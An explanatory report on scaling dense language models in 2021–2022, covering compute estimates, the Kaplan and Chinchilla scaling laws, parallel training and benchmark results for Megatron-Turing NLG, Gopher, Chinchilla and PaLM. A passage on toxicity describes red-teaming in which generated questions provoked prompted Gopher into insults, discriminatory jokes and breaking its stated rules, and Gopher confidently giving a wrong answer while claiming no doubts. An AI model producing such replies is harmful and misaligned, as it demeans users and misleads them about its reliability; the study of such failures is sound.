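# Dense language model scaling, 2021 to 2022: Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

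## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train a neural network on a very large amount of writing, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts fairly well what comes next. Between October 2021 and April 2022, developers announced four notable models: Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA, Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind in London, and PaLM from Google.

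DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and more than four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. The result mattered because most laboratories had been favoring larger models over more text, and had a published rule for doing so.

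### Parameters, tokens and loss

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Gopher's vocabulary had 32,000 entries (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, including repeats. It can differ from the size of the developers' dataset because they may use only part of the data or train on some passages more than once.

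N is the number of parameters, the values in a model that training sets. All the models discussed here are transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and nearly all their parameters are in large grids of numbers that the network multiplies its inputs by.

Developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, to see whether training is working. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, its loss on the token is 0.69, and if it gave one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The loss can't fall to zero on real text because the next word is never completely predictable.

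A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have a huge parameter count and still take fairly little compute to train. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, had 1.2 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as PaLM, but the counts aren't directly comparable because GLaM used only some of its parameters for each token. The four models in this report were all dense. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) called their dense model "monolithic" and thought it unclear whether sparser designs would use each parameter as effectively.

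### Counting the compute

The cost of training a dense model follows from N and D by simple counting. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to nudge every parameter so as to lower the loss, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token. Over D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

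C ≈ 6ND

This estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. The estimate leaves out some computation that depends on how much earlier text the model takes into account at once. By the paper's formula, the omission is small for large models, about 1 percent for Gopher.

For example, DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3.0 × 10^11) = 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP, and its ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, was 1.1.

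Other counts of the same training run differ. Hoffmann and colleagues, adding up the operations layer by layer, give 5.76 × 10^23. Rae and colleagues give 6.31 × 10^23 because they include intermediate results that the chips recomputed to save memory. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, call these two kinds of count "model FLOP" and "hardware FLOP", and warn that the figures are "never directly measured, but always estimated". A gap of about 20 percent between two models' published compute may therefore reflect only a difference in counting method. DeepMind treated the budgets of Chinchilla and Gopher as equal, although by 6ND Chinchilla used 17 percent more.

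The formula also shows what the choice is. A laboratory usually knows its budget before it starts, since it knows how many chips it has and for how long. With C fixed, N times D is fixed too, and every doubling of the model halves the text it can train on. Gopher's budget would equally have paid for 140 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or 70 billion on 1.2 trillion. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the money. A model is undertrained if it saw fewer tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, and overtrained if it saw more. (Overtraining need not be a mistake. Le Scao and colleagues ran their experiments on models of 1.3 billion parameters and 112 billion tokens, far past the optimum, because they wanted small models good enough to tell them something about a big one.)

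Developers can usually afford only one training run at full scale, so they cannot find the best split between model size and data by trial and error. Instead, they train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law that predicts the loss from parameters, tokens or compute, and extrapolate to full scale.

### The rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When nothing else limited performance, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N. It was proportional to N^-0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. For the amount of text, the exponent was -0.095, so doubling the text cut the loss by about 6 percent.

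These two numbers look like an argument for buying text, since a doubling of data helps slightly more than a doubling of size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the apparent contradiction with what Kaplan and colleagues went on to recommend. The way out is that the second figure describes a different situation, in which a large model has a limited stock of text and as much computing as it can use. For a limited compute budget they fitted another formula, in which the loss is a sum of two terms:

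L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, each of which updates the parameters once after a batch of text, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The exponents differ by a factor of ten. Doubling the steps shrinks the second term by about 40 percent, so that term eventually becomes negligible. Doubling the model size shrinks the first term by only 5 percent, but that term remains large. For a fixed compute budget, the fit therefore favors training a larger model and stopping well before its loss levels off.

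The best model size then grew with compute as N ∝ C^0.73. The number of training steps barely grew (C^0.03) and the batch size grew somewhat (C^0.24), so the amount of text, which is their product, grew as D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the text, as Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the figures. With a thousand times the compute, the exponents give a model 155 times larger on only 6.5 times the text. Tokens per parameter fall by almost two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

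"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," published in January 2020, also predicted that its rule for dividing compute would eventually break down. By its measurements, training text must grow in proportion to C^0.54, where C is training compute, to keep a growing model from overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training text at the expense of text in general. The rule supplied much less text. The paper estimated that the rule would fail at around 10^4 petaFLOP/s-days of compute (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Less than two years later, Megatron-Turing NLG reached that compute figure almost exactly.

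The 2020 rule was the best published guide for two years, but its exponents were inaccurate. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and they traced part of the discrepancy to how the earlier runs had lowered the learning rate.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI immediately applied the rule to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier dense model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the scaling analysis as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They had about 500 billion tokens available and chose to train GPT-3 on 300 billion.

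GPT-3's success drew attention to model size. OpenAI tested it few-shot, which meant putting a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and letting the model continue the pattern without further training. Few-shot performance across the benchmarks rose steeply with the number of parameters. OpenAI compared eight models, from 125 million parameters up, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text never varied, the comparison could show the effect of a larger model but not of more text. DeepMind also trained all six sizes of Gopher on 300 billion tokens each.

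Training on 300 billion tokens became something like a standard. Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from 2021, was trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on fewer tokens, 270 billion. Microsoft's announcement post, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, presents this as a sign of "the ability of larger models to learn even faster". People outside the laboratories also compared models by size. When DeepMind announced Gopher, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2021) grouped the company with Microsoft, Inspur and Huawei as developers of dense models with several hundred billion parameters.

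A shortage of text explains little of this, at least at DeepMind, where Rae and colleagues had assembled about 2.35 trillion tokens and used 12.8 percent of them. Microsoft and NVIDIA had less text to spare, having collected 339 billion tokens.

The table compares the four models with GPT-3. Most of the figures come from the developers' papers and announcements, but PaLM's token count comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of skills that appear only in larger models. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher.

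| Model | Announced | Developer | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
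| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 |
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 |

GPT-3's example probably encouraged large models as much as the scaling rule from Kaplan and colleagues did. Their rule called for training text to grow slowly as compute increased. Megatron-Turing NLG's compute budget was 2.7 times GPT-3's, and scaling up from GPT-3 with their exponents gives a model of about 365 billion parameters trained on 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA instead built a model almost 50% larger and trained it on less text than GPT-3. Gopher was also slightly larger than the exponents imply. In the Megatron-Turing NLG paper, Smith and colleagues give their motive as the "impressive qualitative performance improvements" that earlier increases in size had brought, and add that their work "continues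 the trend".

PaLM departs from the rule in the other direction, with a smaller model trained on more text. Its compute budget was eight times GPT-3's, and the same calculation gives roughly 800 billion parameters and 530 billion tokens for a budget of that size. PaLM still had only 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

Judging by the timing, Google probably fixed PaLM's size without knowing the Chinchilla result. It announced PaLM within a week of the Chinchilla paper, and models of this size take months to plan, train and test. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. Google did have Chinchilla's test scores by the day it announced PaLM, because Narang and Chowdhery (2022) compare the two models' scores in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. But such a comparison is easy to add in the last weeks of a project,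 while the number of parameters has to be settled before training begins. Some word of the finding may still have reached the PaLM team earlier, since DeepMind and Google had the same parent company.

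## Training and testing models of 280 to 540 billion parameters

Megatron-Turing NLG was too big for any single chip. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained it on NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model, and they counted 20 bytes for each parameter. Six of these hold the parameter itself, once in a 2-byte format for fast arithmetic and once in a 4-byte format for accuracy. Another six hold its gradient, which is used to work out which way to adjust the parameter and how strongly. The last eight hold two running averages that Adam, the procedure that makes the adjustments, keeps for every parameter. For 530 billion parameters this comes to 10.6 terabytes, which would take the memory of 133 A100s.

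The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the backward pass has used them. Megatron-Turing trained on batches of 1,920 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. Storing only the activations at the boundaries between layers would have taken another 16.9 terabytes for a whole batch. The developers instead split each batch into small portions called micro-batches, added up their gradients, and updated the parameters only after the last one. With one passage per micro-batch, these activations take up 8.8 gigabytes.

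### Splitting one model across hundreds of chips

Microsoft and NVIDIA combined three ways of dividing the work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This method is simple and fast, but it saves no memory. Batch size also limits the number of copies, because more copies need a bigger batch, and too big a batch makes the model worse.

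Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across several chips, which then compute the layer together. The chips have to exchange results at every layer, which is only practical over very fast links, so Megatron-Turing's developers kept each group of chips inside a single server of eight A100s.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to successive servers. Megatron-Turing had 105 layers split into 35 stages, so each server handled three layers and passed its results to the next. With eight-way tensor parallelism in each stage, one copy of the model used 280 GPUs. Each GPU held about 1.9 billion parameters, or 38 gigabytes at 20 bytes per parameter, which left room for activations. Eight copies running in parallel used 2,240 GPUs, the number Narang and Chowdhery give for the training run.

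An assembly line stands partly idle while it fills and while it empties. If MB is the number of micro-batches and PP the number of pipeline stages, the share of the ideal speed that remains is

efficiency = MB / (MB + PP − 1)

With eight copies of the model, each copy gets 240 of the 1,920 passages. If every passage is its own micro-batch, the efficiency is 240 / (240 + 34), or 88 percent. With twelve copies, each gets only 160 passages, and the efficiency drops to 82 percent. Microsoft and NVIDIA measured 126 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) per GPU with eight copies on 2,240 GPUs, and 113 with twelve copies on 3,360, against a peak of 312. By the formula, the longer idle time accounts for somewhat more than half of that decline.

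The published speed for Megatron-Turing NLG, 126 teraFLOP/s per GPU, is higher than the 6ND rule implies. That rule counts six operations per parameter per token, so one batch takes about 1.25 × 10^19 operations. The 2,240 GPUs processed a batch in 60.1 seconds, which works out to 93 teraFLOP/s each, or 30 percent of the peak. The published figure fits if it counts every operation the hardware performed, including those used to recompute activations. At the measured speeds, training on 270 billion tokens would take roughly seven weeks on 2,240 GPUs and five on 3,360.

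The developers found that training stability depended on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the random starting values of the parameters and Adam's settings. If the starting values were spread too widely, the model didn't learn at all. The developers began with batches of 32 passages and increased them to 1,920 over the first 12 billion tokens. The loss on text held back from training was 3.15 after the first billion tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end. Between the first and last of these measurements, the probability the model typically gave the correct token rose from about 4 percent to about 16 percent.

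### Gopher and PaLM on Google's chips

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about five and a half weeks, on 4,096 TPUv3s, Google's neural-network chips. Google links these chips in "pods" of 1,024. Rae and colleagues found the links within a pod fast enough that they needed only data and tensor parallelism there, so they used a pipeline only between pods. Multiplying by the parameter matrices took 51 percent of the chips' time. Overhead included recomputing discarded activations, which took 17 percent, and the pipeline, which took 9 percent.

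DeepMind also saved memory by storing Gopher's parameters only in the 2-byte format. It hoped that rounding up or down at random would make up for the lost accuracy, but later found that this did not fully work.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 next-generation TPU v4 chips without pipeline parallelism. The chips were split into two pods, which worked in parallel on different data. Narang and Chowdhery report that the hardware ran at 57.8 percent of its peak, the highest figure until then for a language model of this scale. Megatron-Turing's 113 to 126 teraFLOP/s come to 36 to 40 percent. Going from 38 to 58 percent is equivalent to adding about half as many chips again. Part of the improvement came from a redesigned transformer layer. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. PaLM computes the two at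 the same time instead of one after the other.

The training text also differed between the projects. DeepMind's collection, MassiveText, has 2.35 billion documents, mostly in English. DeepMind removed low-quality and repetitive pages, near-duplicates, and documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, and found that successive stages of this cleaning improved the model's scores. It then adjusted the mixture for the best results, taking 48 percent from its own selection of web pages, 27 percent from books, and the rest from news, a public web collection called C4, computer code and Wikipedia. Microsoft and NVIDIA drew mostly on the Pile, a public collection, and on two snapshots of the web. They discarded about 80 percent of the text extracted from the snapshots because its quality was too low. They trained on some sources more than three times and on only part of others. PaLM's text was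 22 percent non-English and 5 percent code.

These differences make it hard to attribute a higher score to size alone when the models come from different laboratories. Rae and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own comparisons, in which "Gopher" refers to the model and its dataset together.

### Where size helped

DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Researchers had published scores for other language models on 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best published score on 100. It did best on tests of knowledge and reading. On RACE-h, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for high-school students, it answered 71.6 percent correctly, compared with 47.9 percent for Megatron-Turing, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

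That gap probably overstates Gopher's advantage. DeepMind's prompt listed the possible answers and had Gopher choose a letter. The prompts for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing left the options out, and the testers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. When DeepMind tried a version of this second method on its own models, the small ones improved and Gopher got worse. Some of the 24 points must therefore come from the format, though DeepMind doesn't say how many. ALBERT, a much smaller model with 223 million parameters and special training on RACE, was still far ahead of both at about 90 percent.

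Megatron-Turing's advantage over GPT-3 was modest for a model three times the size. In few-shot tests by Microsoft and NVIDIA, it scored 87.2 percent against 86.4 on LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, and 83.2 against 82.3 on PiQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The gain was much larger on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (84.8 against 77.5). Megatron-Turing was trained on slightly less text than GPT-3, so the small gains are roughly what one would expect if performance was limited more by the amount of text than by model size. They don't prove this, because the datasets also differed.

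Comparing Gopher with smaller models trained on the same text is a cleaner test of the effect of size. Gopher improved on the best model of up to 7.1 billion parameters by more than a quarter on 79 of the 152 tasks, by less than that on 57, and not at all on 16. Accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz rose from 53 percent at 7.1 billion parameters to 94 percent for Gopher. On a task about recognizing figures of speech, it rose from 13 to 53 percent.

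Scaling improved performance on mathematics and logic much less. Gopher did worse than smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. On a task about formal fallacies, all six models scored between 50 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Rae and colleagues concluded that for certain kinds of mathematical or logical reasoning "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". They suspected that the training objective was the cause, because a model can lower its loss more easily by learning associated facts than by learning mathematics. They allowed that a still larger model might run out of easier things to learn and then learn to reason.

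### Worked steps and the GSM8K test

Four months later, PaLM's results seemed to prove them wrong. Google reported that the model solved 58 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, had introduced the test. Each of its roughly 8,500 problems takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The previous best score was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on the collection's practice problems and equipped with a calculator and a verifier, a second model that picks the most promising of many attempts. According to Narang and Chowdhery, children aged nine to twelve average 60 percent.

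PaLM had no such special training. Google used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested three sizes of PaLM on prompts of eight examples, with and without the reasoning steps. This separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of model size.

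| PaLM model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion parameters | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

An external calculator raised the last figure to 58.6 percent, which is presumably the 58 percent in Google's announcement.

Increasing the model from 62 to 540 billion parameters without the worked steps adds 8 points, while adding the steps to the 62-billion-parameter model adds 20. Doing both adds 47 points, well above the 28 from summing the separate gains. The steps did not help the smallest model. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought.

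*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* also tested why writing out reasoning steps helped. To check whether a longer answer helps simply by giving the model more computation, it had models print a row of dots before answering, and the scores stayed near the baseline. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. Asking only for an equation helped little on GSM8K, whose problems are hard to turn into an equation in one step. The model apparently has to write the steps in words and then build on them.

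Rae and colleagues were right about what they had measured, but their result did not establish a limit on what language models could do. Their tests had Gopher pick the most probable option straight away, with no room for working, and under similar conditions a model almost twice as large still failed four out of five GSM8K problems. Wei and colleagues noted that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Even with chain of thought, performance does not depend on size alone. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, reached only 14.3 percent, less than half the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

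Projections based on model size alone can be far off, as an earlier forecast for the same test was. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend of their fine-tuned models (models given further training on the task) and estimated, "naively" in their word, that a score of 80 percent would take 10^16 parameters, more than 18,000 times as many as PaLM has. They gave this estimate as a reason to look for better methods, and their verifier raised scores about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80 percent with small models by training them on problems and solutions written by a larger model and adding a verifier. Without the verifier, a model of 1.3 billion parameters scored 68.2 percent.

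*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 working with the company's model Claude. It also reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

### Toxicity, bias and a polite prompt

DeepMind also tested whether larger models produce more toxic text, using Perspective API, an automatic classifier for rude or disrespectful comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Rae and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations for each of about 10,000 sentence openings from the web, some of them toxic. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations, and larger models matched the toxicity of the opening more closely than smaller ones. This effect of size leveled off at around 7.1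 billion parameters. Without an opening, the models produced little toxic text, slightly less than their training data contained, and size made no difference.

Larger models were also better at recognizing toxicity. DeepMind showed them 20 labeled comments and asked them to judge new ones. Gopher scored about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the smaller models scored near or below 0.5. Classifiers built for the task do considerably better, and Gopher's judgments were biased against some social groups.

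The bias tests showed no such clear trend. One compared the probabilities the models gave to male and female words after "The {occupation} was a", for various jobs. The result did not rise or fall consistently with size, and it changed when "was" was replaced with "is", so it reflects the fragility of the test more than it reflects the models. In another kind of test, a classifier rated how positively the models wrote about different countries, religions, races and occupations, and size again had no clear effect. Larger models were better at choosing which of two people a pronoun referred to, but they still did worse when the right answer went against a gender stereotype.

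Every model predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English. Predictions for both improved at about the same rate as model size increased, so the gap remained. A model of any of these sizes would therefore work less well for the writers of the African American English tweets.

Gopher on its own doesn't respond like a chatbot. Given the question "What am I thinking?", it produced text such as a diary fragment or a blog post. DeepMind therefore began each conversation with a prompt that described Gopher as a respectful, polite and inclusive partner and gave an example of how it should talk. With this prompt, larger models no longer gave more toxic replies to toxic questions, and from 117 million parameters up, toxicity mostly fell slightly with size. Larger models are better at following the tone of the preceding text, which here included an instruction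 to be polite. DeepMind also trained Gopher further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, and in 1,400 comparisons people liked the result exactly as much as the prompted version.

The prompt did not make Gopher reliable. In reply to a user, it gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 (it is 0) and wrote that it had no doubts about its answers. In parallel work, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to generate questions designed to provoke the prompted version. Some of the replies contained insults or discriminatory jokes, and some mentioned a rule before breaking it.

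### When to deal with the harms

Rae and colleagues argue that developers should address some harms during pretraining, the long first training run on general text. These include leaks of private information and poor performance for some languages and social groups. They argue that developers can handle many other harms better afterwards, through measures such as fine-tuning, monitoring, staged release and rules for particular applications.

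One of their reasons is speed. A laboratory can fine-tune a model fairly quickly, but it can't repeat a run of five and a half weeks on 4,096 chips every time it finds a mistake or the facts change. They also think that the right behavior depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation program may have to reproduce it to be accurate. And one model may have to both write answers and check them. Filtering all toxic text out of the training data can make it a worse checker, because it needs examples of such text to learn to recognize it. DeepMind's results fit this last point, since the models that were best at recognizing toxicity were also the most likely to continue it.

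Rae and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their argument for waiting. Whether later measures work for a given harm is an empirical question, and if they fail, "mistakes will be locked in until the next LM is retrained". DeepMind had little evidence on this question in 2021. The polite prompt helped against crude provocation but failed against Perez's more determined attack, and the paper did not test other remedies for toxicity or bias. The case for waiting is strongest where a harm depends on the application and weakest for harms like the dialect gap, which was already present in the raw model's predictions.

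## Estimating the best model size for a budget

DeepMind used small training runs to estimate how best to split a compute budget between model size and amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then estimated the compute-optimal model size in three ways.

One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best model size from training curves. The paper trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and plotted loss against compute. The lower edge of these curves shows the lowest loss any model reached for each amount of compute. The paper took the best model at 1,500 points along this edge and fitted a power law. Parameters and tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute, so a laboratory with 100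 times the compute should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times the text. Kaplan's exponents give a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times the text.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also estimated the best model size by fixing the compute budget. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, it trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotted against model size, the final loss forms a U-shaped curve, because a small model lacks capacity and a large one is trained on too little text. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size, which grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The same procedure gave exponents of 0.50 on the web collection C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

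They also fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best size follows from the formula by calculus. A budget of C pays for D = C/6N tokens, which leaves the loss depending on N alone:

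L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty shrinks and the text penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as the lost text costs. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is one half. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.46.

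### The mistake in the fitted formula

The small differences between the exponents 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 lead to quite different model sizes. For Gopher's budget, the formula gave 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave more than 60 billion. DeepMind chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, at the top of the range of estimates.

The formula's result differed from the others because of a software problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and color of the dots in one of DeepMind's plots, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's stated range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead DeepMind researchers then explained that their program had averaged the errors over the data points instead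 of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit.

The paper rounded β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in DeepMind's files. This rounding alone lowers the formula's best model size for Gopher's budget from 40 to 33 billion parameters and makes the estimate worse.

The corrected fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected fit has an exponent of 0.51 for model size and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for the original fit. For Gopher's budget, it gives 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion. The mistake therefore didn't change DeepMind's main recommendation, since the other two methods didn't use the formula.

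### What the rule implied for existing models

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so its training compute C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². The best model size for a budget is therefore the square root of C/120. PaLM's budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would suit about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens, and Megatron-Turing's would suit about 85 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens.

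The calculation can also start from a model size and give the training data and compute for which that size is best. By Hoffmann and colleagues' training-curve estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what OpenAI used. A 520-billion-parameter model should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, which takes 3.43 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times PaLM's compute and 40 times Megatron-Turing's.

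The corrected formula can be used to estimate how much each model was limited by its size and by the amount of text it was trained on. The losses below are the formula's predictions for each combination of size and amount of text on DeepMind's data, not measurements.

| Model | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
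| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| PaLM | 0.040 | 0.093 | 1.950 |

Megatron-Turing NLG had nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher, but this lowered the size penalty by only 0.01, and training on less text cancelled half of that gain.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla and giving it largely the same tests as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. Several of these exceptions involved mathematics or logic, where extra size had also helped Gopher least. On the RACE-h reading test, with the same style of prompt for both models, Chinchilla scored 82.3 percent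 and Gopher 71.6.

Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher, but its unprompted output was about as toxic. On Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of 25,000 samples was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

The comparison with Gopher doesn't test only the split between model size and training data. Chinchilla also used AdamW, an improved version of the Adam optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and data mixture, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the optimizer and precision changes on a model with 680 million parameters, it performed clearly better. These improvements probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead, but DeepMind doesn't say how much. Chinchilla's training text was also four times as long, and so more likely to include passages from the tests, which led the researchers to put less weight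 on tests of pure text prediction.

DeepMind also tested its estimate of the best model size in a small controlled experiment. It trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size by Kaplan's rule, and one with 2.80 billion, close to DeepMind's own estimate. Both used the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. At larger scale, Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores, although Megatron-Turing NLG had used almost 50 percent more compute. However, DeepMind had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales to check the trend.

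### Why PaLM's win doesn't refute the law

Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 language tasks. PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, so it looks like the kind of model that DeepMind had advised against.

The law compares ways of spending the same compute budget, but PaLM's budget was about four times Chinchilla's. PaLM had more parameters and less text than Chinchilla, and the corrected formula predicts a lower loss for it, 1.950 against 1.974. For the same compute as PaLM, the formula predicts an even lower loss, 1.938, with 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. It also predicts that a better split between parameters and text could have matched PaLM's loss with about 40 percent less compute. To refute the law, Google would have had to train a model of about 145 billion parameters with PaLM's compute and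 data and find that it did worse than PaLM, but none of the three PaLM models was that size.

### Why Kaplan's answer was different

Kaplan and colleagues had asked the same question two years earlier and got an exponent of 0.73. DeepMind attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the decrease ends at about the same time as the run. Kaplan and colleagues had spread the decrease over about 130 billion tokens for every model and used the losses partway through as the results for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high then, so the losses were worse than those of short runs with a decrease matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend curves slightly, so projections from very small models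 can mislead.

The learning-rate explanation, though reasonable, was mostly wrong. Two 2024 studies tested it, and both found that the schedule hardly changes the best split.

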